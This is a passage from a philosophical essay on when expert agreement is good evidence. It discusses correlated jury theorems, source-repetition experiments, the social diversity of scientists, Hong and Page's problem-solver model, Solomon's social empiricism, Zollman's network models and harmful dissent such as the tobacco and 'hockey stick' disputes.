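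Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann revised the jury theorem in 2013 to allow for such common causes. If we hold fixed only whether a claim is true, experts' opinions are still not independent, because misleading data or a flawed textbook would push them all the same way. If we also hold fixed everything that influences all of them, including the available evidence, the remaining differences come from influences private to each expert, and independence becomes plausible. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) uses the same structure to describe financial consultants who work from one dataset. Each recommendation is an independent, imperfect reading of that dataset, so any flaw in the data affects them all.

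On this account, an expert's reliability varies from question to question. Suppose that the common evidence is helpful on 80% of questions, where each expert is right 80% of the time, and misleading on the other 20%, where each is right only 30% of the time. Overall, each expert is right 70% of the time, as in the earlier example. A very large group will nearly always get the first kind of question right by majority vote and the second kind wrong, so its chance of being right approaches 80% rather than the 100% in Condorcet's theorem. If ten such experts all affirm a claim, the likelihood ratio is about 15, far below the 4,800 for ten independent experts, even though each has examined the evidence and nobody has copied anyone.

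Better reasoning by each expert would not remove this limit if the evidence itself is misleading. New evidence without the same flaw might remove it, which is one reason to want varied lines of evidence behind a consensus.

### Do people discount repeated sources?

Many people who rely on agreement seem to pay little attention to where it comes from. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) mentions an analysis of blogs that deny climate change. More than 80% of the blogs relied on one person, who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had done no relevant research.

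The psychologists ran five experiments, each with 240 online participants in the United States. In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four articles that said it would, each citing a different expert, and one that said it would not. A second group read the same five articles, except that the four positive ones all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

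The second group's average rating was 13 points higher than the third group's, though the two groups would have answered alike if participants had counted only the original experts. It was only 2 points below the first group's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants picked the cited experts from a list at well above chance, so they had noticed the sources. The result was much the same when students' essays about a Swedish tax replaced the news articles, and when participants had to identify the sources before giving their ratings.

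In the fourth experiment, participants first said whether they would find articles more believable if they cited different sources or all cited the same one. Half chose different sources, 16% chose the same source and a third saw no difference. Among those who chose different sources, four articles with four experts raised agreement by 20 points over the group with one article on each side, and four articles with one expert raised it by 14. The 6-point gap was again not significant.

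Yousif and colleagues conclude that people judge consensus superficially, but these judgments may be partly reasonable. As they acknowledge, readers might assume that several journalists cited the same economist because she was the best qualified, much as a guru's following can be a sign that he is good. People may also discount repetition slightly. In the first four experiments, ratings were always slightly lower when the articles had a common source, and the samples could have been too small to detect a small discount. When the psychologists removed the most extreme ratings from the third experiment, the difference became significant.

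The articles in the fifth experiment reported students' claims that they had, or had not, seen a bear on a school campus. Four articles based on four witnesses raised agreement by 23 points, while four articles based on one witness raised it by 4. People evidently can discount repetition when they understand how the source could know the answer. They do this much less for economic forecasts, where they can't easily tell what a second expert would add.

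A later experiment, *Social meta-inference and the evidentiary value of consensus*, varied the number of people, posts and distinct arguments on each side of a social media dispute. The number of posts influenced participants most, the number of people had some influence, and the variety of arguments had little. A few people who post often could therefore look like a much larger consensus, even to readers who can see how few they are.

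## Which kinds of social diversity make agreement trustworthy

Experts who never copy one another can still make the same mistake if the same company pays them all. Miller argues for social diversity, his third condition, by imagining a scientific consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. In his example, epidemiologists find no significant correlation between the two, and laboratory studies suggest that smoke becomes less carcinogenic as it reacts with the open air. The studies don't seem to share any doubtful assumption, but an outsider then learns that tobacco companies supported all of them, directly or indirectly.

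Knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement, because the companies may have rewarded leading researchers for convenient evidence. That evidence may then have convinced everyone else, including scientists who never took any money.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the funding matters. Suppose that honest studies would all find passive smoking harmless 80% of the time if it were harmless and 1% of the time if it were harmful, so that their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 80. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the money steered the results, and that steered studies would all find passive smoking harmless 90% of the time, whether or not it was. The ratio drops to 3. If publicly funded scientists then reach the same conclusion, and would do so 80% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, the ratio rises to 24.

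### Is diversity just varied evidence under another name?

A critic could say that the evidence in this example only looked varied, because a shared funder is a hidden common flaw, like the shared preparation technique that produced the mesosome. Anyone who insisted on truly independent evidence would then not need a separate condition about people. In his 2024 book, Miller allows that the consilience may be merely apparent, but replies that discovering this takes social diversity, or awareness that it is missing.

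That is a good answer for an outsider, who can find out who paid for a study far more easily than she can tell whether two methods share a fault. It doesn't show that diversity would still add much if she already knew the evidence was independent, though she hardly ever knows that.

Miller compares social diversity to the design of a clinical trial. A confounder is a factor other than the treatment that could explain why one group of patients does better. Researchers balance the groups for confounders they know about, such as age and sex, and assign patients at random to deal with those they haven't thought of. Similarly, we know that money and smoking habits may sway opinions about tobacco, so we should look for agreement between scientists with and without industry ties, and between smokers and non-smokers. More general diversity among scientists guards against influences nobody has thought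 of.

Social diversity deals with unknown factors less well than random assignment does. In random assignment, chance decides who gets the treatment, but scientists choose their field, often because they already think its questions important, and then go through similar training. A group can vary in sex, nationality and employer and still share whatever drew its members to the subject.

The comparison also implies that mixed membership is not enough. To rule out a confounder, researchers compare people who have it with people who lack it. If 95 of the 100 scientists behind a statement have industry money, an outsider needs to know what the other five think.

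### Money and employers

Financial diversity guards against results that suit whoever pays for them, so it matters most when someone stands to gain or lose by the answer. As Miller recounts, from the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s tobacco companies heavily funded research and advocacy that denied that smoking causes lung cancer or that passive smoking does harm. Drug companies had little reason to support the bacterial theory of peptic ulcers, because a single course of antibiotics would replace the antacids that patients kept buying.

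Which conclusion a person's interests favour matters as much as whether she has an interest at all. Suppose a tobacco company's scientist has a 20% chance of publicly accepting that smoking is harmful if it is, and a 1% chance if it isn't. If she accepts it, the likelihood ratio in favour of harm is 20. If she denies it, the ratio in favour of harmlessness is only about 1.2, because she would probably have denied it anyway. So an outsider should look for people who agree against their own interests, not just for people with different interests.

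A scientist with no financial stake in a theory may still depend on an employer. Rejecting Lysenko's theory was dangerous for Soviet biologists even if they had no money riding on it. Including scientists from different employers helps when those employers have different interests, which is why Miller asks for researchers from both the public and private sectors. It would have done little for the 1956 radiation panel, because geneticists had an interest in protecting their field's standing whichever university they worked for.

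### Disciplines and countries

Specialists can all fail to notice where their knowledge doesn't apply. In 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated grazing land in Cumbria, in northern England. Radiologists confidently predicted that caesium levels in the plants and lambs would soon fall, but they were repeatedly wrong. Miller explains that their model came from observations of alkaline clay soils, which hold caesium tightly. In Cumbria's acid peat, the caesium stayed mobile and plants kept taking it up. Consulting more radiologists would have helped little, but someone who knew the local soil might have spotted the mistake.

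The right mix of disciplines depends on the question. In May 2020, Israel's National Security Council set up a panel on how to lift the country's coronavirus restrictions. Its members were all men, but an outsider had more reason to worry that most were physicists who had never done research on health.

Scientists in different countries sometimes reason differently too. Miller says that French physicists and chemists in the nineteenth century favoured abstract mathematics, while their English colleagues preferred mechanical models. A result that both accepted was less likely to be a product of one national style. The parliamentary report on Britain's early response to COVID-19 said that the consensus between advisers and government had left Britain less open to other countries' approaches, such as earlier lockdowns and border controls. Foreign experts might at least have made the advisers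 defend their assumptions. National diversity should help less in a field whose members everywhere use the same textbooks, data and journals.

### Political values

Political diversity could rule out the possibility that people agree only because they accept whatever evidence favours their preferred policies. Miller therefore wants both liberals and conservatives among those who agree. Tucker shows how to use such diversity by comparing the religious backgrounds of evolution's supporters with those of creationists, but this comparison can't show how often political diversity prevents mistakes.

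A politically lopsided field is also hard to interpret. Climate scientists might favour cutting emissions because they have concluded that emissions are dangerous, in which case their politics result from their findings and are not a source of bias. The outsider learns more from scientists who accept a finding that is awkward for their politics. On questions with no political implications, such as the composition of the earth's core, she can probably ignore how scientists vote.

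### Gender and social position

The case for demographic diversity rests largely on hypotheses that uniform groups failed to consider. Miller cites Emily Martin's argument that biologists pictured the egg as Sleeping Beauty and the sperm as Prince Charming, and so overlooked the egg's active part in fertilisation. Feminist anthropologists similarly criticised the "man the hunter" theory of how culture developed. They argued that stereotypes of inventive men and passive women had kept researchers from seriously considering other theories that fitted the same evidence and gave women a positive role.

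These cases show that a shared stereotype can narrow the alternatives a field considers. They can't show how common the problem is, because scholars picked them as examples of bias. They also don't show that a few women in the field would have solved it. Evelyn Fox Keller argued that the maize geneticist Barbara McClintock's unusual methods and theories stemmed partly from her being a woman. McClintock's work went unrecognised at first, although it eventually won a Nobel Prize.

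One objection is that science produced many good theories while excluding most of humanity. Miller replies that the old consensuses may have deserved less trust than people gave them, and that diversity is a matter of degree. He also thinks the point extends beyond biology and the social sciences, and cites Roy Wagner's argument that gendered language blinded mathematicians to some implications of the "stable marriage" theorem. If Wagner is right, a more diverse group of mathematicians might have discovered more. But the mathematicians missed implications rather than accepting a falsehood, so outsiders were not wrong to trust the proof.

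Social position can also give people knowledge that experts lack. Miller points out that health officials who drive know less than bus passengers about which restrictions on public transport are realistic. Such knowledge matters much more for claims about whether a policy will work than for claims about how a virus enters a cell.

### Norms for hearing critics

McClintock's experience suggests that a community needs to listen to its unusual members as well as admit them. Longino's four norms describe what listening involves: public venues for criticism, response to that criticism, recognised standards, and authority based only on ability and expertise. If colleagues ignore a researcher because of her sex, their community violates the norms on response and authority, even if she can publish in a journal and cite clear standards.

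Longino wants scientific communities to be actually diverse as well as open. She regards the absence of women and ethnic minorities as a serious cognitive flaw, even when nobody intended it, because the community loses potential critics.

Goldman objects that creationists might satisfy these norms while evolutionary biologists violate them. The objection is strong because the norms don't specify whose criticism a community has to answer. A diversity requirement resolves the half about creationists, since their shared religious commitment is an obvious rival explanation of their agreement, but it doesn't establish when biologists may stop replying to criticism. Miller reports that Solomon and Alan Richardson also object that scientists have achieved successful knowledge without following the norms, so a violation is at most a warning sign.

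Oreskes built on Longino's account in 2019. As Miller reports her checklist, an outsider should ask whether:

- the members bring different perspectives, including different ideas, theoretical commitments, preferred methods and personal values
- the community has considered different methods and lines of evidence
- dissenters have had ample opportunity to make their case
- the community is open to new information and able to criticise itself
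- its members differ in age, gender, race, ethnicity, sexuality, country of origin and the like

The checklist usefully treats diversity of perspective and demographic diversity separately, so that neither can substitute for the other. But none of its five questions is about money, so a demographically varied community with lively debates might pass even if tobacco companies funded all its research. Oreskes discusses conflicts of interest elsewhere in the book, when writing about dissenters, but an outsider should also ask about them when scientists agree.

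### Can better handling of evidence replace diversity?

Stegenga (2014), in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, gives social diversity a secondary role. He argues that when experts meet to combine many kinds of evidence on a disputed question, they should consider all the available evidence (inclusivity), judge it by all the relevant criteria (evidential complexity) and narrow the range of opinion about the hypothesis (constraint). A varied panel tends to help with the first two, because different disciplines bring different evidence and notice different features of it. But variety doesn't guarantee that a panel will consider everything, and a narrow panel could in principle do so.

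Diversity can even make it harder to consider all the evidence and reach agreement. At a conference on how influenza spreads, some infectious-disease physicians objected that there was no direct evidence, such as from randomised trials, and called the clinical evidence unconvincing. Stegenga thinks that including their discipline risked leaving out relevant evidence. He also thinks that agreement becomes harder to reach as a panel becomes more varied. Climate scientists could not have agreed if their community had included committed sceptics. He therefore recommends adding diversity only as long as it improves the treatment of evidence.

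Stegenga concludes that formal methods are not necessarily better than expert meetings at achieving constraint, since different statistical reviews of the same hypothesis can contradict one another. This is more cautious than Miller's reading, which takes Stegenga to propose more rigorous assessment as the alternative source of constraint.

One of his own examples also suggests that social uniformity doesn't necessarily constrain a group's conclusions. The chairman of the 1956 radiation panel opened its meeting by encouraging the geneticists to convey certainty and agreement, but their estimates of the danger differed by more than a factor of a thousand.

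Stegenga and Miller are partly answering different questions. An organiser who wants a panel to reach a conclusion has reason to worry that too much diversity will prevent one. But diversity also makes an agreement less likely to be wrong if the panel does reach one, so an outsider judging that conclusion has reason to welcome the difficulty. The panel still needn't include people who would reject the claim whatever the evidence, since they would be just as likely to dissent if it were true as if it were false.

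Better assessment also can't correct every bias in the evidence. In the passive-smoking example, a careful reviewer might find faults in the studies the companies funded, but she couldn't assess studies they chose not to fund or weigh results she didn't know they had buried.

### Hong and Page's model of diverse problem solvers

Cognitive style, the way people represent and tackle problems, is the kind of diversity that theorists have studied most precisely. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, compared groups in a computer model that works as follows:

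1. The computer arranges 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100.
2. Each problem solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, in a fixed order. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers.
3. A solver looks ahead by her first step length and moves if the solution there is better. She does the same with the second and third, then starts again, and stops when none of the three leads to an improvement. Her ability is the average value she reaches from all 2,000 starting points.
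4. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped. They go round until nobody can improve the solution.

For example, a solver with steps of 1, 4 and 11 who starts at point 194 first looks at point 195. If that is no better, she looks at 198. If 198 is better, she moves there and looks at 209.

Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while groups of ten randomly chosen solvers reached 94.53. When step lengths could go up to 20, the averages rose to 93.52 and 96.08.

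The best solvers did worse together because they resembled one another. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) lists the nine best solvers from one run, all with steps of 4 and 12. Together they used only five of the twelve possible step lengths, while nine random solvers would use about eleven on average. A group gets stuck only where every member is stuck, so a group with a wider range of step lengths is less likely to get stuck.

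However, the solvers differed so little in ability that it had little chance to affect the result. In a typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so picking a team at random lowered its average ability by about 1.5 points. Candidates for a research post usually differ by more than that. *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2022) argues that the model's problem-solving task is too simple for exploring the trade-off, and offers a version in which ability matters more.

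### Thompson's criticism and later tests

Hong and Page also proved that, under three assumptions, a random group of solvers beats a group of the best solvers from a larger pool for some group sizes. They assumed that no solver always finds the best solution, that some solver can improve on any solution short of the best, and that one solver is better than all the rest.

The mathematician Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that the theorem needs the further assumption that no two solutions have the same value, and that it is trivial with that assumption. Suppose there are six types of solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls almost certainly produce a group with all six types, which will always find the best solution. If the die is rolled ten thousand times instead, the best fifty solvers are almost certainly all copies of the best type, and together they do no better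 than one of them alone. Employers can't choose among thousands of copies of each applicant, so the theorem doesn't apply to hiring.

Thompson thinks the computer experiment shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity. She built groups with the maximum possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than a typical random group. But the measure is poor because it compares step lengths place by place, so it treats (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, though both solvers use the same steps. In a run that Thompson prints, with steps up to 20, the ten best solvers have a total diversity score of 120 and ten random ones have 131. The gap is much larger if we count the different step lengths in each group, which number 10 for the best solvers and 19 for the random ones. Grim and colleagues also report that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones.

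Grim and colleagues also confirmed the original result. On 1,000 random landscapes, nine random solvers beat the nine best 97.6% of the time. They object mainly to calling the best solvers experts. Because the values in the model follow no pattern, a solver's success on one landscape is luck and does not predict how she will do on another. Real experts can solve new problems in their field. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring solutions similar values, some solvers' ability carried over to new landscapes, and groups of these experts typically outperformed more diverse groups. The outcome also depended on how the members worked together and how many methods were available.

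Diversity sometimes beats ability, but an organisation can't use Hong and Page's model to tell whether its own problem is one of those cases. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, finds that their models provide no reliable evidence of when diversity wins. Hong and Page limit their result to differences in how people represent and solve problems, so it doesn't cover gender or ethnicity, and they warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. Miller argues that the two kinds of diversity are hard to separate in practice. People from different backgrounds tend to go to different colleges and learn different skills, and a uniform group may not know what it is missing.

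### Discovering the truth and vouching for it

An outsider who relies on a consensus wants to know how likely the experts would be to agree if they were wrong. Hong and Page instead asked which groups find good solutions, and Kevin Zollman used models of scientific networks to study how communities arrive at the truth.

A small extension of the model shows that the two questions are related. Suppose the members of a group examine a proposed solution and agree that they can't find a better one. With five step lengths between them, they would agree 77% of the time for a solution worth 95 and 33% of the time for one worth 80, a ratio of 2.4. With eleven step lengths, the figures are 57% and 9%, a ratio of 6.6. The more varied group agrees less often, as Stegenga would expect, but its agreement is better evidence of a good solution.

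In other cases, diversity brings one of the two benefits without the other. A tobacco company's scientist who concedes that smoking causes cancer may contribute no new idea or data, yet her agreement is valuable evidence. A newcomer from another discipline may improve the science by suggesting the hypothesis that everyone later accepts, but if her colleagues accept it only because they trust her, their agreement adds little evidence beyond her own judgment.

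Diversity helps discovery most while the alternatives are still open, which is why Oreskes stresses the early stages of investigation. But the agreement is good evidence only if the people who agree at the end are diverse. A field that began with many perspectives may have lost the people who held the unpopular ones, so an outsider should ask who left as well as who remains.

Miller cites a 2017 book by Page for the claim that social diversity generally improves the performance of real teams, provided they deal with friction between their members, but he doesn't say by how much. Even a large improvement would not settle how much an outsider should trust a diverse group's agreement. If mixed teams wrote more original or more widely cited papers, they would be better at discovery, but their conclusions might be no more reliable. A direct test would take claims on which diverse and uniform groups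 had each agreed, and compare how often later work by other methods upheld them. It would also have to match the groups for ability and for the difficulty of their questions, since a difference in either could explain the result.

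## Solomon's social empiricism and the case for lasting disagreement

A diverse community with high standards may never agree, and Miriam Solomon thinks this is often right. In *Consensus in Science* (2001) she argues that science has often progressed without consensus, so consensus has no special connection with progress or truth. Her book *Social Empiricism*, from the same year, sets out when a field should stay divided. If she is right, agreement may sometimes be a sign that scientists have dropped a theory too soon.

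### Decision vectors and empirical success

Solomon counts a theory as empirically successful if it predicts new phenomena, explains known ones or helps people control natural processes. Rolin and Wray (2008) explain in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy* that she divides decision vectors, the factors that incline scientists towards a theory, into two kinds. Empirical vectors cause scientists to prefer empirically successful theories. Striking data are an example, because a theory must have at least some data to attract people in this way. Non-empirical vectors include peer pressure, competitiveness, deference to authority and a taste for simple theories.

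Solomon doesn't ask scientists to rid themselves of non-empirical motives. The desire for fame leads some people to do better research and others to commit fraud. A stubborn scientist may keep a neglected theory alive until someone finds better evidence for it. Solomon therefore judges the community and asks only that each scientist work on a theory with some empirical success. She has two rules for the community:

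- Empirical vectors should favour each theory in proportion to its empirical successes.
- Non-empirical vectors should be equally common among all the theories that have some success.

Suppose doctors have two theories of an illness. The first, that it is an inherited defect, has six successes, including explaining why the illness runs in families. The second, that it is an infection, has three, including explaining why the illness comes in seasonal outbreaks. Neither theory can explain the other's successes. If 30 empirical vectors influence the field, 20 should favour inheritance and 10 infection. If there are also 20 non-empirical vectors, 10 should favour each theory. Inheritance then has 30 of the 50 vectors and, if all are equally strong, gets 60% of the research effort, slightly less than the two-thirds that its successes alone would justify.

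Solomon concludes from these rules that consensus is appropriate only when one theory has all the empirical successes available in its field. If two theories have s₁ and s₂ successes, the second should get a share s₂/(s₁ + s₂) of the empirical vectors, which is zero only if s₂ is zero. Even if inheritance had 99 successes and infection had one, infection should keep 1% of the empirical vectors and half of the non-empirical ones.

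This derivation needs a small repair, which is to credit a theory only for successes that its rivals can't match. Einstein's mechanics accounts for everything that Newton's does and more, so it meets the condition for consensus. But Newton's theory also has many successes, so without the repair the two rules would give it a large share of the effort.

### Can anyone count successes?

The six successes of the inheritance theory might be that the illness is unusually common among patients' parents, children, brothers, sisters, twins and cousins. A critic could count these as one success, that the illness runs in families. Inheritance would then have one success and infection three, so infection would deserve three-quarters of the empirical vectors instead of one-third. Successes also differ in importance, since a cure presumably counts for more than an explanation of one symptom. *A more social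 epistemology* (Wylie, 2008) introduces a symposium in which commentators questioned both Solomon's account of empirical success and her method for judging whether vectors are fairly distributed.

Her condition for consensus is easier to apply because it doesn't require a count. An outsider only has to ask whether any rival theory explains or predicts something that the favoured theory can't. Experts may disagree about that too. Supporters of the inheritance theory, for example, could dismiss the seasonal outbreaks as coincidence.

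### Who would make the distribution fair?

According to Miller, Wylie had objected in 2006 that the social factors that prevent good deliberation also prevent a fair distribution of decision vectors. If doctors ignore the infection theory because its supporters work at obscure hospitals, for example, the same prejudice will probably deny those supporters grants and posts. Solomon doesn't explain how a field could overcome this. Longino thinks an account of consensus should tell us whom to trust in a scientific debate, and that Solomon's can't because it doesn't analyse how decision vectors affect inquiry.

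Solomon makes science policy makers, including those who decide on funding, responsible for correcting the distribution. Rolin and Wray doubt that policy makers could do this. Scientists usually report their evidence but seldom their ambitions, and those with ties to an industry or a religious group may hide them. Solomon's own examples of non-empirical vectors include the religious beliefs of the captain of the *Beagle*, which she thinks influenced Darwin's acceptance of natural selection. It is hard to imagine a funding body detecting such an influence, let alone balancing it. Policy makers' judgement may also be no more reliable than scientists'.

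Rolin and Wray add that a funder who wants to keep an unpopular theory alive needs to know only that it has some empirical success. This seems right, and it makes the second rule largely useless in practice. They also think individual scientists have a duty to defend or revise their choice of theory when someone challenges it. Without that duty, a field could divide its effort perfectly and still stagnate, because the groups working on each theory would never have to answer one another.

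### Working on a theory and believing it

Naomi Oreskes writes in *The devil is in the (historical) details* (2008) that arguably no theory in history has met Solomon's standard for consensus, not even plate tectonics, which Solomon treats as the ideal case. An outsider who waited for a consensus that met this standard might therefore never defer to anyone.

Solomon could reply that scientists should aim at empirical success, so it doesn't matter if justified consensus is rare, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide what to believe. Solomon does better to separate which theories scientists should work on from which theory is probably true. Suppose the inheritance theory is 98% likely to be right and the field has 1,000 researchers. Moving 50 of them to the infection theory would hardly slow work on inheritance, and it could save many lives if the infection theory turned out to be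 right. Meanwhile, outsiders can rely on the inheritance theory.

Solomon's rules are about research effort, so they are not a good test of when to defer. But they do suggest checking, for any consensus, what happened to the rival theory's successes. An outsider has a reason to trust the agreement if supporters of inheritance can now explain the seasonal outbreaks, but if they simply stopped mentioning the outbreaks, the agreement may have formed too early.

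### Zollman's model of premature agreement

A field can also abandon a good theory because its members share their results too quickly. Zollman (2007) studied this possibility in a model that two economists devised. Each scientist chooses between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. She uses whichever she thinks is better, sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and revises her opinion by Bayes' rule. Using the old method reveals nothing about the new one, so if everyone gives up on the new method after a run of bad luck, nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake.

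A small version shows how this happens. Three doctors know that an old treatment works for 50% of patients. A new one works for either 60% or 40%, and each doctor starts out 80% confident that the new one is better. Each gives it to ten patients in the first year and abandons it if her confidence falls below 50%. A doctor who sees only her own results will abandon it if it works for three patients or fewer. If all three pool their results, they will all abandon it if it works for 13 or fewer of the 30. In the intermediate case, the doctors form a line, so the middle one sees everyone's results and the other two see only their own and hers.

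| Who sees whose results | All three give up a better treatment | All three give up a worse treatment | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everything | 4.8% | 71% | 15 |
| Doctors in a line | 1.4% | 43% | 32 |
| Each sees only her own | 0.02% | 6% | 340 |

Doctors who share everything are the most likely to abandon a better treatment after one year, but they are much quicker to abandon a worse one. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for an outsider who learns that all three doctors have abandoned the treatment. This is much stronger evidence against the treatment when the doctors have shared less, though it happens less often.

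Zollman's simulations showed the same trade-off over longer periods. In some settings, a community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results, but more reliable communities took longer to reach the right answer. Isolation isn't ideal either, since a doctor who has wrongly given up on the treatment needs to hear from colleagues who are still testing it.

Strong prior views can also protect a community from bad luck. If the three doctors start out 99% confident and share everything, the chance that they all give up a better treatment in the first year is less than 0.1%. Zollman (2009) found in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* that either limited information or extreme beliefs can keep scientists working on different theories for long enough, but that with both, they stay divided indefinitely and never converge on the better theory. For example, a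 doctor who starts out 99% confident in a treatment and sees only her own ten patients would still be 63% confident if it failed all of them.

Zollman's advice to limit communication applies to fewer cases than his first results might suggest. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the model's settings and found that less connected communities did better only when the problem was hard, meaning that there are few scientists, each gathers little data, and the two methods are nearly equally good. If each of the doctors treated 100 patients a year instead of ten, for example, the chance that pooling would lead them all to abandon a better treatment would fall from 4.8% to about 0.01%.

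Rosenstock and her colleagues point out that real communities can rarely tell which part of the range they are in, so they shouldn't restrict communication because of such models. They consider the benefit of temporary diversity more robust. An outsider therefore shouldn't distrust a field merely because its members communicate a lot. She has more reason to worry if a closely connected field settled a hard question quickly, on little data, and nobody has tested the alternative since.

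### Agreeing that the deliberation was adequate

When experts remain divided, they may still agree that their deliberation was adequate, which is all that Beatty and Moore ask of dissenters. A dissenter who vouches for the process gives an outsider useful evidence, because she wanted a different result. Suppose that a panel of twelve votes nine to three for a claim. If the deliberation was adequate, the chance of this vote was 30% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. If the deliberation was inadequate, the chance was 30% either way. An outsider who thinks adequate and inadequate deliberation equally likely should give the vote a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. She then learns that all three dissenters consider the process adequate, which would happen 80% of the time if it was and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The ratio rises to 3.9. If she started at even odds, her probability that the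 claim is true rises from 63% after the vote to 79%.

The proposal has limits. Dissenters may praise the process out of loyalty or because they will need the majority's goodwill later. People who would reject the claim no matter what the evidence showed can also refuse to approve any process, so their refusal shouldn't count as a veto. Miller says it remains to be seen how realistic the proposal is.

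### Medical consensus conferences

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried for decades to produce agreement through its Consensus Development Program, which convened panels to issue statements on disputed medical questions. Solomon criticised the program in *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015). She argues that a conference can help only when there is enough evidence to answer a question but experts haven't yet seen that there is, and that the NIH usually missed this period. In her view, a consensus statement is premature before then and redundant once the evidence is already clear.

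Solomon also doubts that deliberation is a good way to find the truth. Miller notes that the psychological evidence is mixed. Jürgen Habermas cites studies in which critical discussion brought people closer to the truth, while Solomon and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cite others in which it made groups more extreme. Solomon and Sunstein would rather have experts form their judgements separately and then combine them. Deborah Tollefsen argues in *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork* that the value of deliberation depends on how particular research teams work. *Collaborative Research, Deliberation, and Innovation* (2014) objects that consensus in scientific specialties doesn't come from deliberation. Solomon's worry about groupthink may therefore not apply to ordinary scientific consensus, but it still applies to consensus conferences, where a panel does deliberate.

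*Commentary from Miriam Solomon* says in its abstract that Solomon appreciates the importance of the conferences in medicine in her 2015 book, and Miller reports that she thinks they help to spread information and give it legitimacy. But she objects that they don't speed up discovery or make their conclusions more likely to be true.

Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel replied to such criticism in 2014 by distinguishing two sorts of consensus. An academic consensus is agreement on a question internal to science, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure. An interface consensus is agreement on a question that arises where science meets policy, such as whether doctors should offer the drug to everyone over 60. Ordinary research may never address the second sort of question, so a conference can contribute something new by answering it. The conference can also give the reasons for its answer,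 which a tally of separate opinions can't provide.

This is a good defence of holding conferences, but it changes what an outsider can infer from their agreement. Whether to offer a drug to everyone over 60 depends partly on how much people mind its side effects and its cost, and medical experts have no special authority on that. A useful statement would separate the parts that rest on evidence from those that rest on such judgements. Solomon's point about timing still applies to the parts that rest on evidence.

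### Acting while scientists disagree

Governments often want agreement among scientists before acting. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argued in 2013 that this demand sets a standard too high for science to meet. According to Miller's summary, they also think it gives the public the false impression that scientists all agree and may silence legitimate dissent. According to the abstract for the symposium *Consensus and Dissent in Science*, the drive for consensus can also obscure value judgements.

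Governments needn't wait for scientists to agree, because the confidence needed to act depends on what is at stake. Suppose a filter costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of harm if a chemical is dangerous. The filter is worth fitting if the chemical is more than 10% likely to be dangerous, so a government that thinks the probability is 40% should fit it, even though most experts may doubt the danger. If the filter cost £60 million, a 40% probability would not be enough. In either case, further research might be worth paying for, depending on whether it could change the decision and how much harm would occur in the meantime.

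A layperson can treat a disagreement as proper when each side can explain something the other can't, and both answer criticism and keep testing their views. In that case, she shouldn't simply back the larger side. In the illness example, 60% of the research effort goes to the inheritance theory, but that doesn't make the theory 60% likely to be true. Ten of the 30 vectors in its favour are non-empirical, and the other 20 reflect a count of successes that critics could reasonably dispute.

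She can still believe what both sides accept, for example that the illness runs in families and comes in outbreaks. The theories may also both be partly right, since people could inherit a vulnerability to an infection. If she is a patient, a safe and cheap antibiotic may be worth trying even if she thinks infection is the less likely cause. She would need much more confidence in either theory to justify a dangerous operation.

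If the experts later agree, she should find out what changed. In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, Solomon argues that laypeople can and should critically evaluate how experts reach a consensus. New evidence that explains both the family pattern and the outbreaks would be a good reason to end the dispute, but the retirement of the last doctors who worked on infection would not be.

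## When dissent harms inquiry

Dissent usually helps science. Even mistaken critics can expose a weakness in a theory, which its supporters then repair, and their presence may be a sign that the majority judged for themselves. But for decades tobacco companies paid for research denying the harms of smoking, which mainly prolonged a dispute that the evidence had settled. Philosophers call such dissent epistemically detrimental, meaning that it hinders the growth of knowledge. Miller thinks an outsider can safely ignore such dissent when assessing a consensus, whereas appropriate dissent shows that the question is still open.

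Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, names three harms that dissent can cause. Scientists spend time on objections instead of research, bad-faith critics can frighten them away from some lines of inquiry, and settled questions start to look open.

All three may have occurred in the dispute over the "hockey stick", a graph of past temperatures in the northern hemisphere that rises steeply in the twentieth century. Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published it in 1998. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither a climate scientist, criticised it in 2003 and 2005. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, describe what followed. A *Wall Street Journal* article widely publicised the criticism, and Congressman Joe Barton then wrote to Mann demanding his funding sources, his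 computer code and a detailed account of his work for the IPCC. Mann complained that replying took a great deal of time and required legal advice. Congress held hearings a year later, although a National Academy of Sciences review had by then largely supported the graph.

It is harder to show that such attacks change what scientists conclude. Oreskes and her co-author Erik Conway say a colleague told them that some scientists in IPCC discussions avoided strong claims for fear that contrarians would attack them. Several studies have found that IPCC reports underestimated emissions and sea-level rise. Fear may be part of the reason, but scientists also generally guard more carefully against false alarms than against missed dangers. Biddle and Leuschner accept that the question needs more research. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* adds that such criticism can create conditions in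 which people develop intellectual vices.

### Why motives are a poor test

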